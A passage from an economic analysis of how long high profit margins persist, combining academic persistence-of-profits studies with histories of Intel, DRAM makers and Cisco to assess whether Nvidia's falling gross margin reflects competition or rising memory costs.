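### Disputes over the equation

Estimates of λ vary with the sample and the method. Gschwandtner gives the mean estimate in Mueller's book as 0.49, which implies a half-life of about a year. *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2013) cites work by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French on more than 2,000 American firms over 32 years, in which profitability moved about 38% of the way back to its mean each year. That implies a λ of 0.62 and a half-life of about 17 months. Both half-lives are short compared with the decades over which differences in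 long-run profit levels persist.

A more serious problem is that the equation gives each firm one long-run level for the whole period. A company that earned 70% above the norm for 25 years and normal profits for the next 25 would average 35% above the norm, and could be wrongly classified as having a permanent advantage. *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run* (Cable and Gschwandtner, 2004) studies 156 American companies using a model that lets the level drift, and estimates where each firm's trend stood in 1999. By this method, 108 of the firms, nearly 70%, differed significantly from the norm, 55 of them above it. By the standard equation, 73 firms (47%) did, 39 of them above. The two methods classified only 94 of the 156 firms in the same way. The flexible model predicted held-back observations better for 100 firms.

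A more flexible model can also lower the estimate of persistence. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, in *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited*, also used fifty years of data on more than 150 American companies. Their model allows profits to wander for a while with no pull towards the average, as long as they return eventually. They concluded that the high persistence found with the standard equation often results from the equation's form. The choice of model clearly affects the answer, although the two papers partly measure different things. Cable and Gschwandtner counted firms with profits away from the norm, while Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner looked at how profits move over time.

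Canarella, Miller and Nourayi (2012), in *Firm Profitability*, tested whether profits return to a mean, using three measures of profitability for American companies in ten sectors from 2001 to 2010. The usual tests indicated that they do, but those tests assume that firms' profits move independently of one another, which is untrue in a recession. After correcting for this, they found sectors where profits showed no tendency to return to a mean. Ten years that include a financial crisis are a short record for such tests, and they advise some caution. They also cite a study by McMillan and Wohar in which above-normal profits lasted longer than below-normal ones.

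Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, argue that old firms all earn the same rate of profit in the long run. They studied 5,266 listed American companies, excluding banks, from 1980 to 2012 and focused on the 498 that lasted the whole period. The median survivor earned operating income of about 9.5% of its assets a year, and the average distance from that median was 5.8 percentage points. The spread of profits across survivors in one year matched the spread of a single survivor's profits over many years, as if every firm drew its results from the same distribution. A firm-by-firm test found only nine clear exceptions, including two trusts that were largely sheltered from competition and had profit margins almost ten times the sample average.

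This conflicts less than it seems to with Gschwandtner's finding that long-run levels differ. Mundt and colleagues found convergence only among firms that had survived for about 25 years. Younger firms' profits still varied with characteristics such as size and productivity. Their test also allows each firm its own speed of adjustment, so a company that adjusts slowly can stay above 9.5% for many years without counting as an exception. In the earlier *Gibrat's Law Redux* (2014), Mundt, Milaković and Alfarano found that large, diversified and capital-intensive companies adjusted most slowly. Passing the test also means only that the data do not rule out a common rate. Both findings are compatible with a single company earning high profits for a decade or two.

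Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, analysed 36 studies together and found moderate persistence in profits. He also found publication bias towards results that show persistence, so true persistence is probably somewhat lower than the published average.

### Which firms keep their profits

Mueller's evidence points to market share as a predictor of which firms keep high profits, but later results disagree. *Explaining the persistence of profits* (Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, 2008) let λ change from year to year with the firm's circumstances, using data on 156 companies over 1950–99. It found that profits persisted more in concentrated industries but less in firms with larger market shares. In Gschwandtner's sample for 1980–99, market share had a small positive effect instead. Industry concentration is the more dependable predictor of the two, but even that relationship was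 weak among her fifty-year survivors.

Industry growth could make profits more persistent, because incumbents have less need to cut prices, or less persistent, because they may find it harder to hold their share. Among the fifty-year survivors, profits persisted more in industries where the number of firms was growing. In the 1980–99 sample, profits persisted less in such industries.

Gschwandtner also found that the profits of surviving firms adjusted slowly towards their long-run levels in aircraft and computer peripheral equipment, but quickly in pharmaceuticals, organic chemicals and concrete. She attributes the quick adjustment to low sunk costs. That fits Stiglitz's argument that sunk costs protect incumbents, but it is an odd explanation for pharmaceuticals, where research is a large sunk cost. The comparison also rests on few firms per industry, because her 85 survivors came from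 61 industries, so most industries must have had only one.

### How soon competitors enter

Unlike these studies, *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) dates the arrival of competitors, using 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's commercial introduction and the start of entry by later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced in 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort attribute the change largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage, and also to growing markets.

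The 3.4-year interval covers only the time until competitors enter, and prices may take much longer to fall. AMD, Google and Amazon already design accelerators, yet Nvidia's gross margin is still about 75%. The profit studies also suggest that early entry and lasting profits can coexist. The interval before entry shrank by about nine-tenths over the century, yet the most profitable firms of 1980–99 kept a larger share of their lead in profitability than those of 1950–72. The comparison is loose because one study follows products and the other follows large companies that sell many products, but it is consistent with models in which several suppliers can enter a market before its margin falls much.

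### From profit rates to Nvidia's margin

All these profit rates are profit divided by assets, so they can fall while the gross margin stays the same. Suppose a chip designer has assets of $100 billion and earns $50 billion a year after tax, a return of 50%. If it keeps the money as cash and its sales don't grow, its return drops to 33% after a year, when its assets reach $150 billion, and to 25% after two, when they reach $200 billion. The persistence equation would show a rapid fall in excess profit, although no rival had entered and no price had changed. Conversely, if a company cuts its prices but sells much more from the same assets, its gross margin can fall without its return falling.

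Firms as profitable as Nvidia are also rare in these samples. Only six of the 157 companies in the fifty-year study had long-run profitability more than double the norm. In the distribution that Mundt and colleagues fitted to surviving firms, a return on assets of 50% or more would occur about once in 2,100 annual results. Nvidia's operating income in its latest quarter equals $310 billion a year, so its return is above 50% unless its assets exceed $620 billion.

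Gschwandtner's selection may have made firms with exceptional, long-lasting profits even rarer in her sample, because she left out survivors with extreme values and those whose profits never settled. She reports that results for all 187 survivors were not substantially different, which is reassuring about the averages but less informative about a single extreme firm. The statistical test she used is also weak on short records, so some of the firms it removed may have had profits that did settle.

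An extreme profit could last longer than a moderate one if a barrier to entry produced it, or fade sooner if a shortage did. In the 1980–99 sample, the top third of companies started with the largest lead of any period and kept about two-thirds of it, but that is an average over 31 companies, most of them far less profitable than Nvidia is now.

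## Histories of earlier dominant hardware makers

The most profitable companies in Gschwandtner's fifty-year study kept about half of their lead on average, but that average doesn't show how some leaders lose their margins and others keep them. Memory chips, Intel's processors and Cisco's network equipment are three well-documented cases. Each was essential to a computing boom, as Nvidia's chips are now.

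### Intel against AMD, 1993–2009

A central processor (CPU) runs a computer's general programs. IBM put an Intel processor in its first PC in 1981, and most PC software since then has relied on Intel's set of basic instructions, called x86. A rival therefore has to get a licence to make x86 chips or persuade software companies to rewrite their programs. AMD had a licence, and Intel and AMD together sold about 95% of PC processors. Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA tried to enter the market during the 1990s and early 2000s, and all failed.

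The most detailed study of this period is Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), which uses quarterly prices, production costs, processor speeds and sales for Intel and AMD from 1993 to 2004. Intel's average price was about $220 in 2000 dollars and its estimated production cost was about $45, so it kept roughly 80% of the price before paying for research.

AMD's K6 chip narrowed Intel's lead in speed in 1997, and its Athlon matched Intel's chips in mid-2000, though AMD's research budget was about a quarter of Intel's. Even while AMD had the faster chip, its share of sales never rose above 22%. The model fits this low share only if buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast one from AMD.

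That is almost Intel's whole average price, so the figure probably includes more than brand loyalty. AMD had few factories, and Intel's contracts with PC makers may have kept it out of some of the market. The European Commission found that Intel's terms required HP to buy at least 95% of its business desktop processors from Intel, according to *Changing the Game* (2026). An EU court annulled the Commission's findings on such rebates in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete. According to a case study by the consultancy Bates White, Intel argued that AMD lost sales because of disappointing products, a weak brand and poor execution. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle their dispute.

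### What prices would have been without AMD

There was no period without AMD to compare with, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market and removed AMD from it. In the model, each firm sets a price every quarter and decides how much to spend on research. Success raises its chip's speed by 20%, and catching up is easier than pulling ahead. Buyers already own a processor, which doesn't wear out, and decide whether to replace it now or wait for a better one. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's seven main parameters so that it reproduced 15 features of the real data, such as average prices and how often each firm's best chip improved. They then simulated 10,000 copies of the industry for 300 quarters each.

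| Simulated market | Average price | Gross margin on production cost | Quarters in which the best chip improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $194 | 77% | 60% |
| Intel alone | $297 | 85% | 62% |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | $147 | 71% | 50% |

The margins in the table are converted from the study's markups over cost. AMD's presence lowered the average price by about a third but the margin by only eight percentage points, because production cost was a small part of the price with or without AMD. A second firm as strong as Intel would have halved the monopoly price and still left a margin of 71%. This is far above the 50% that two equal firms earn in the simple Cournot model, partly because buyers see the two brands as different and both firms keep prices up to preserve future demand.

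Without competition from AMD, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster. A monopolist of a durable product competes with its own past sales, and replacements made up 82% of PC purchases in 2004. Intel therefore had to give owners a reason to upgrade, and without AMD it would have earned more when they did. Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because higher prices would have outweighed the faster progress.

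The result on innovation probably doesn't carry over to AI accelerators. In the model, it reverses if enough first-time buyers enter the market, because a monopolist then depends less on upgrades. Nvidia's sales are growing so fast that most of its chips must be adding to what customers already own. The price result probably applies more widely, although the model fits the data imperfectly. It predicts an average AMD price of $123, when the actual average was $100, and a formal statistical test rejects it. The model also leaves out entry and exit, so it can't show whether Intel's margin would have attracted a third firm.

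### Intel after AMD moved to TSMC

AMD's designs fell behind in the late 2000s, and it almost disappeared from servers. Intel's gross margin was between about 60% and 66% in every year from 2010 to 2018, according to TickerLeague, a financial data site. Intel's 10-nanometre process, meant for chips in about 2016, reached volume production only in late 2019, and in its 2020 annual report Intel was still planning to raise output. With no strong rival to take advantage, the delay had little effect on Intel's margin at first. It was 62.6% in 2015 and 61.7% in 2018.

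AMD stopped making its own chips in 2009, when it spun off its factories. In 2019 it began selling server processors that TSMC made on a better process than any Intel had in volume production. TSMC could afford that process because phone makers also paid for it. For decades a rival to Intel had needed factories as good as Intel's, but AMD could now compete by paying TSMC to make its chips in better ones.

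Intel's gross margin fell to 55.4% in 2021, 42.6% in 2022 and 32.7% in 2024. The early part of this fall seems to have come more from rising costs than from price cuts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Q4 2021*, Intel's server business sold 17% more units in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, at an average price 4% higher. Intel reported that its company-wide margin still fell from 56.8% to 53.6%. Tom's Hardware blames strong competition from AMD and Intel's new manufacturing process, which was less profitable than the old ones.

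The thirteen-point drop in 2022 came largely from PCs. Figures from Stock Analysis on Net imply that revenue in Intel's PC business fell by $9.4 billion that year, from $41.1 billion to $31.7 billion, and that operating profit fell by the same amount, which means costs didn't fall at all. Factories cost about the same to own whether they are full or half empty, so the slump in demand after the pandemic hurt Intel much more than it would have hurt a company that buys its chips from a foundry. Intel's overall operating margin fell from about 31% in 2019 to 3.7% in 2022 and −22% in 2024, according to PortfolioSavvy's *INTEL CORP Annual Operating Margin in % from 2016 to 2024*. The 2024 figure includes large write-downs, many on factory equipment, so it exaggerates the damage from that year's competition.

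Cloud companies' own processors came later and are harder to measure. Amazon introduced its Graviton server processor, which uses the Arm instruction set instead of x86, in 2018. In one quarter of late 2021, Intel's shipments to hyperscalers fell by 5% while its shipments to businesses and governments rose by 53%. The drop is equally consistent with a move to Arm or to AMD, and the usual market-share figures don't settle which, because they count only x86 chips. Arm processors in the cloud also can't explain the collapse in profits at Intel's PC business.

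The manufacturing delay therefore seems to be the main cause of Intel's decline, but it led to lost sales only because AMD and TSMC offered an alternative, and to a crisis only because the PC market slumped. Nvidia faces a different mix of risks. It uses TSMC, as AMD, Google and Amazon do, so a rival is unlikely to overtake it by using a better manufacturer. It also has few factory costs to cover during a slump, although its large purchase commitments could have a similar effect.

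Intel's recent results are an example of share and margin moving in opposite directions during a shortage. In the second quarter of 2026, its share of x86 processors for PCs and servers fell below 70% for the first time since 1995, according to Mercury Research counts reported in Martin (2026), *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*. AMD's share of x86 server processors rose to 34.5%, from about 27% a year earlier, and would be 46.4% if AMD counted the chips it sells for networking and storage as Intel does. Total server shipments grew by nearly 20%, so Intel's grew by about 8%, while its data-centre revenue grew by 59%. The extra revenue growth must come from higher prices, more expensive models or other products in the same division.

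By the third quarter of 2026, AMD had a 35.5% share of server processors (Lilly, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*, 2026). Intel's gross margin had still risen from 38.2% to 43% in a year (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). Intel couldn't make enough server chips to meet demand, so losing share cost it little. But it expects its margin to fall to 37.1% in the next quarter, so the recovery isn't secure.

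### Memory chips from America to Japan to Korea

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory, and HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM chips. Makers build ordinary DRAM to common standards, so a customer can usually replace one supplier's chips with another's without changing software. A DRAM leader therefore lacks the protection that x86 gave Intel and has to stay ahead on cost and memory per chip.

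Intel sold the first successful DRAM chip in 1970, and another American company, Mostek, led the market later in the decade. In Japan, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu joined a government-sponsored research programme from 1976 to 1980, and by the early 1980s Japanese firms sold most of the new 64-kilobit chips. Makers in both countries built plants to meet fast-growing demand from PCs and game consoles, but console sales fell by more than 90% between 1983 and 1985.

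The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $3.50 to $0.35 by 1985, according to *FAB / VOL. II*, an anonymous business history. A maker with a 75% margin at $3.50 would have had to cut its cost per chip by 60%, from about $0.88, to break even at the new price. Mostek failed, and Intel and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM.

Gluts like this are severe because plant costs are sunk. If a chip costs $2, of which $1.50 is for the plant and 50 cents is for running it, a maker that sells at $1 loses $1 on each chip, but it would lose $1.50 if it shut down. So every maker keeps producing, and prices stay below full cost until demand grows or a maker runs out of money. When prices are high again, makers build new plants, which take a few years to finish and then cause the next glut.

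American firms accused their Japanese competitors of selling below cost to drive them out, so that the Japanese firms could later raise prices together and collect monopoly profits (Flamm 1993). If that was their plan, it depended on keeping new competitors out after the Americans left. But when the American and Japanese governments agreed on minimum prices for Japanese chips in 1986, Korean makers entered the market and undercut those prices.

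Samsung had entered the memory business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron. *FAB / VOL. II* puts its accumulated losses by the end of 1986 at more than $300 million. This exceeded the chip subsidiary's equity, so the rest of the Samsung group had to cover the losses. The memory business made its first profit in 1988. In the same period, a government laboratory ran a joint research project for the Korean makers. Samsung developed the first 64-megabit DRAM in 1992 and then held the largest share of the market for 20 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. By then, American makers were bringing a dumping complaint against the Korean makers too.

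Samsung's entry into memory chips is a practical example of Stiglitz's theoretical point that a subsidy covering the cost of entry can lower prices a lot. Samsung survived five years of losses, which an independent start-up probably couldn't have done. Buyers got cheap memory, and shareholders and taxpayers in two countries paid for part of it.

Japanese firms held more than 70% of the commodity DRAM market until about 1990 but only roughly a tenth some years later, although they remained good at the technology. Korean makers as a group passed them in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, soon after a price collapse in 1996 and a financial crisis that hit Korea's chipmakers hard. Shin (2015) describes how a technically strong Japanese firm also lost ground in flash memory, which keeps data without power. Toshiba developed new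 generations sooner, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce them and took the lead.

Korean DRAM makers were no safer than the leaders before them. In 2002 Hynix, the third-largest DRAM maker, was close to bankruptcy. Micron had walked away from talks to buy it, and Samsung wasn't interested, according to The Globalist's *Memory Loss* (2002). Its creditors, including state-controlled banks, kept it in business. Makers expanded again in 2006 and 2007, and prices crashed in 2008, yet no maker wanted to cut output first. Qimonda, a German maker, failed in 2009. In the third quarter of 2011 the industry's revenue fell by 15.8% to $6.8 billion, and Japan's Elpida narrowly held third place ahead of Micron, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Takes Record Share of Global DRAM in Q3*. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year.

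This left three main producers: Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, the former Hynix. Thirty years after Samsung's entry, the market had fewer large suppliers than when it began, and the survivors are the firms now profiting from the HBM shortage. Consistent gross margin figures for this period are hard to find because most of the makers were divisions of much larger groups that didn't publish them, but the prices and bankruptcies are clear enough. Competition in DRAM wiped out margins several times, each time through overcapacity, and the losses then drove out some competitors.

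### Cisco against Juniper

Cisco makes routers and switches, the machines that direct data through networks. Its sales grew from $0.7 billion in fiscal 1993 to $6.4 billion in fiscal 1997. Its gross margin slipped from 66.7% in fiscal 1995 to 65.2% in fiscal 1997. In its annual report, Cisco (1997) attributed the decline to component shortages in 1996 and to a shift towards cheaper products for small and medium-sized businesses, which it expected to keep reducing the margin.

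Juniper Networks, which sold its first router in 1998, became a serious competitor to Cisco in the most advanced part of the market, the core routers that carry traffic for telecoms companies. Its later M160 was the first router to move internet traffic reliably at 10 billion bits per second, and eWeek described Cisco as scrambling to match it. The table gives quarterly figures from the research firm Dell'Oro, which Computerworld, CIOL and Computable reported at the time. Cisco's revenue in the last column is its share multiplied by the size of the market.

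| Quarter | Core-router market | Cisco's share | Juniper's share | Cisco's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2000 | $373 million | 80.2% | 17.3% | $299 million |
| Q2 2000 | $503 million | 75.4% | 22.4% | $379 million |
| Q3 2000 | $681 million | 69% | 30% | $470 million |
| Q4 2000 | $836 million | 65% | 34% | $543 million |
| Q1 2001 | $753 million | 59% | 38% | $444 million |
| Q2 2001 | $535 million | 60.3% | 34.7% | $323 million |

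Cisco lost 15 points of core router market share during 2000, but its core router sales were 82% higher by value at the end of the year than at the beginning. The end of the telecoms boom, rather than competition from Juniper, hurt Cisco in 2001. The market shrank by more than a third in two quarters, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory that it no longer expected to sell. The write-off reduced that year's gross margin by about ten percentage points.

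Cisco also won back customers, but share in this market followed whichever firm had the newest fast router. Computable credits Cisco's gain in mid-2001 to a new router fast enough to compete with Juniper's. In the wider category of all routers for telecoms companies, Cisco's share rose from 64.6% in 2001 to 70% in 2002, while Juniper's fell from 20.1% to 16.3%, according to Network World. Then Juniper released a faster model, the T640, and its share of core-router revenue rose from 16% to 23% in one quarter, IT World Canada reported. Cisco's best router was two years old by then.

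Competition from Juniper did no lasting damage to Cisco's margin. Cisco reported a gross margin of about 70% for the nine months to April 2003 and 69% a year later, both higher than before Juniper existed and contrary to what Cisco had predicted in 1997. Core routers brought in only about a tenth of Cisco's sales in 2000, so Juniper was competing for a small part of its business. Customers' staff also knew Cisco's software and had built whole networks around it, so replacing one core router didn't end their dependence on Cisco.

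Cisco's margin eventually fell to about 60% in the nine months to April 2015. Cisco (2011) admitted to "some bumps in the road" in a year when its sales passed $43 billion. Cheaper rivals and the shift to cheaper products could both have lowered the margin, and the accounts don't separate their effects. The fall of ten points over twelve years, during which sales more than doubled, was much smaller than the textbook prediction.

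### How long each stage took

These cases show that a manufacturing delay can do a leader little harm until a capable rival appears, that state or parent-company money can sustain an entrant through years of losses, and that a rival can take a fifth of a market without moving the leader's margin. They are poor evidence of how often any of this happens, because people write histories of dramatic events. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) remarks that fewer people would have written about chips if foreign competitors hadn't challenged American leadership. Fewer books are written about a leader that earned a 60% margin for thirty years without incident, or one whose margin vanished before anybody noticed it. Nikon and Canon are also famous because they lost the lead in lithography to ASML.

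The intervals also depend on which rival counts as the first credible one. In the table, it is the first with a comparable product on sale in volume. AMD met that test twice, with the Athlon and with its first server chips made by TSMC. Intel's margin stayed high for more than 18 years after the Athlon appeared, but it fell sharply within three years of the server chips. Someone who predicted quick erosion in 2001 would have been wrong, as would someone who concluded in 2018 that Intel was safe because its margin had lasted so long.

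| Leader and challenger | High margins by | Credible competitor | Loss of share | Fall in gross margin | Years from competitor to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, against AMD's Athlon | 1993 (about 80% on production cost) | 2000 | Small; AMD stayed at or below 22% while its chips were faster | None lasting; 61.7% in 2018 | More than 18 |
| Intel, against AMD with TSMC | 2010 (66.1%) | 2019 | AMD at about 27% of x86 servers in mid-2025, 35.5% in late 2026 | From 55.4% in 2021 to 42.6% in 2022 and 32.7% in 2024 | 3 |
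| American DRAM makers, against Japanese | 1970s | Late 1970s | Early 1980s | By 1985, when prices had dropped 90% | About 7 |
| Japanese DRAM makers, against Samsung | Late 1980s | 1988 | Samsung first in 1992, Korean makers together in 1998 | 1996 price collapse | About 8 |
| Cisco, against Juniper | 1995 (66.7%) | 1998 | From 80% to 59% of core routers, 2000–01, then partly recovered | None lasting by 2004 (69%); about 60% by 2015 | More than 6, at most 17 |

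## Company accounts: Nvidia's margin and why it moves

Intel's margin began to fall in 2021 mostly because its costs rose, although it faced a strong rival by then. Nvidia also expects its margin to fall. Its accounts and its suppliers' accounts help show whether competitors or suppliers are responsible.

### The margin since fiscal 2023

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2023 covers most of calendar 2022. The table gives its gross margin under standard accounting rules, from its annual reports and quarterly releases. Nvidia also publishes an adjusted margin, but it has changed which costs the adjustment excludes. NVIDIA (2025) reported adjusted operating expenses of $3.8 billion for the quarter to July 2025, but a year later the company reported $5.4 billion for the same quarter.

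| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Data-centre revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 56.9% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 47.5 | 72.7% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 115.2 | 75.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 193.7 | 71.1% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 60.5% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 46.7 | 41.1 | 72.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 73.4% |
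| Quarter to January 2026 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 81.6 | about 75 | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 96.2 | 89 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 74.8% |
| Forecast, quarter to January 2027 | 130.0 | none given | 71–72% |

The two lowest figures are mostly the result of unsold stock. In fiscal 2023 demand for gaming chips collapsed, and Nvidia wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, which lowered its margin by about eight points. In the quarter to April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Without that charge, its margin would have been about 71% for the quarter, and about 73% for fiscal 2026 instead of the 71.1% that NVIDIA (2026) reported.

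Launching a new generation of chips has also lowered the margin. It peaked at 78.4% in the quarter to April 2024, when Nvidia was selling mature Hopper chips. A year later, as the more complex Blackwell systems took over, it had fallen to about 71%, excluding the China charge. It recovered to 75% by January 2026. The dip and recovery took less than two years, and no rival accelerator caused either. The next forecast dip coincides with the launch of Vera Rubin, so launch costs may explain part of it.

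### The forecast

In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that input costs were rising but that the company was working "to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia kept its gross margins in that range for the next four quarters.

On August 26, 2026, Kress gave up that target. She blamed the price of memory, which she said had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027 (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). She forecast a margin of 74% for the quarter to October, a low point of 71–72% in the quarter to January, and 72–73% in fiscal 2028. The recovery depends on price increases that Nvidia has already "executed" with customers and that take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Nvidia's chief executive,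 Jensen Huang, described the announcement as ripping the band-aid off (Moriarty, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, 2026).

Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to October was lower than analysts expected, but its forecast of 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 was far above their 44%, according to S&P Global (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that on December 1 Kress reaffirmed an updated growth forecast of about 75%. If Nvidia meets its forecasts, fiscal 2028 revenue will be about $740 billion, and gross profit will rise by about 72% despite a lower margin than now.

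Nvidia's margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, better than forecast. One possible reason is that it was still using memory it had bought at lower prices. In July it held $32 billion of inventory, equal to about four months of its cost of sales. But Nvidia still expects a margin of 71–72% for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the November results, so the cheaper memory may only have delayed the decline.

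### How a memory price increase reaches the margin

Suppose that memory is 35% of an accelerator company's costs, a lower share than Epoch AI estimates for chips alone because Nvidia also sells racks and network equipment. If memory doubles in price, total cost rises by 35%. A company with a 75% margin spent $25 for every $100 of sales, and now spends $33.75. If it keeps its prices the same, its margin falls to about 66%. If it adds the extra $8.75 to its price, it earns the same $75, but on sales of $108.75, so its margin is 69%. To get back to 75%, it has to raise its price by 35%, which also raises its profit per unit by 35%.

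The choice between these prices affects how attractive it is for a buyer to design its own chip. In the earlier example, a merchant chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A custom chip does 70% as much work and costs its buyer $20,000 each, plus $1 billion for design. In the next table, each chip contains $3,500 of memory, and the price of that memory doubles.

| Merchant chip's price | Margin | Gross profit per chip | Buyer's saving per custom chip | Custom chips needed to break even |
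|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase, $40,000 | 75% | $30,000 | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| Unchanged, $40,000 | 66% | $26,500 | $4,500 | about 222,000 |
| Only the added cost, $43,500 | 69% | $30,000 | $6,950 | about 144,000 |
| Enough to restore 75%, $54,000 | 75% | $40,500 | $14,300 | about 70,000 |

Expensive memory hurts a custom chip more than a merchant chip, because the custom chip needs as much memory but does less work. If the merchant supplier raises its price only by the added cost, designing a custom chip becomes slightly less attractive. If it raises its price enough to restore its percentage margin, the number of chips a buyer needs to break even on a custom design falls by almost half. A supplier worried about custom chips therefore has a reason to accept a lower percentage margin when its costs rise.

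Nvidia's forecasts are close to what would happen if it raised prices by exactly as much as its costs rose. Its cost of goods was $25.20 per $100 of sales in the October quarter, and would be $28.50 at the midpoint of its forecast for the January quarter. If memory made up 35% of the October costs and accounts for the whole increase, the average price Nvidia pays for memory has to rise by 37%. If Nvidia then adds the extra $3.30 to its prices, its gross margin becomes 72.4%, which is within its forecast of 72–73% for fiscal 2028.

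But Kress expects memory to become more expensive in 2027. If Nvidia's costs rise 20% above their October level, it would have to raise prices by 10% to get a margin of 72.5%. That increase would be about twice the added cost, and Nvidia's profit per chip would be 7% higher than now. So its margin could fall as forecast while it earns more on each chip.

### Relocation or erosion

A chip leader that is losing margin to rivals has to cut prices to keep its customers, while one that is losing it to suppliers can hold or raise them. Nvidia is raising its prices. Its CFO, Colette Kress, said in August that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that the company expected only 70% growth because it couldn't get enough supply. With demand exceeding supply, Nvidia has little reason to offer discounts.

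Revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity is less informative. According to FactSet's transcript, Nvidia's possible sales per gigawatt rose from $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Much of that increase comes from selling more of the data centre's contents, including processors and network equipment. Nvidia also says that Vera Rubin processes 30 times as much per megawatt as the last Blackwell systems. If so, the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 95%, even though the price of equipment per gigawatt has risen by 60%. Buyers can therefore benefit from better chips without Nvidia's margin falling.

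The main weakness of the memory explanation is that the price of a sold-out product shouldn't depend much on its cost. With a fixed number of chips to sell, a company earns most by charging the price at which demand equals supply, whether each chip costs it $10,000 or $13,500. If Nvidia can raise its prices now and still sell everything, it could probably have charged more before memory became expensive. It may have held back to keep long-term customers, to avoid complaints, or to discourage customers from designing their own chips. The last reason would mean that the threat of entry already limits Nvidia's margin, but its accounts would look the same under any of the three.

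Nvidia's sales by customer type offer some support for the view that competition is eroding its margin. Neoclouds (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing), industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion of data-centre products in the October quarter, 195% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's figures imply that hyperscalers' purchases grew by about 71%. Hyperscalers have their own chips, so we would expect their purchases to grow more slowly if those chips were taking some of Nvidia's orders. But 71% is still rapid growth in a year when supply was constrained, and hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, so some of their demand is counted in the other group.

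Nvidia might also be giving discounts that don't appear in its gross margin. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers. It also guarantees some data centres' revenue, supports some customers' credit, and gives certain large buyers longer to pay. Nvidia expects developers whose purchases depend on its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. If it eventually had to cover a tenth of those sales, the cost would be 2.5% of revenue, and counting it as a discount would lower a 72.5% margin to 71.8%. Two months' free credit at 6% interest is worth about 1% of the price. These concessions would have to be much larger to lower Nvidia's margin substantially, although a collapse in demand could make them that large.

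In November 2025 Kress said that large Chinese orders had not arrived because of geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China". Competition in China doesn't explain the expected fall in Nvidia's margin, because the company's forecasts leave out sales of data-centre processors there. The few Hopper chips that Nvidia shipped to China in the July quarter made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue and earned a lower margin than the rest of the business, so leaving them out should raise the average slightly.

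Managers would rather blame a falling margin on a supplier than on a competitor, so their explanation needs evidence from outside the company. The suppliers' accounts provide some.

### Margins across the supply chain

The table gives gross margins from the companies' annual results, rounded to whole percentage points. Their fiscal years differ, so the table uses the fiscal year that overlaps most with each calendar year.

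| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 57% | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| TSMC | 60% | 54% | 56% | 60% |
| Micron | 45% | −9% | 22% | 40% |
| AMD | 45% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| Broadcom | 67% | 69% | 63% | 68% |

Micron's margin then more than doubled, to 84.9% on an adjusted basis in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in late May 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Micron’s Gross Margin Just Beat Nvidia’s. Nvidia’s Memory Problem Explains Why*. If Micron's cost per unit stayed the same, its average price has roughly quadrupled since fiscal 2025. This strongly supports the relocation account, because the money Nvidia says it is paying for memory shows up in a memory maker's results.

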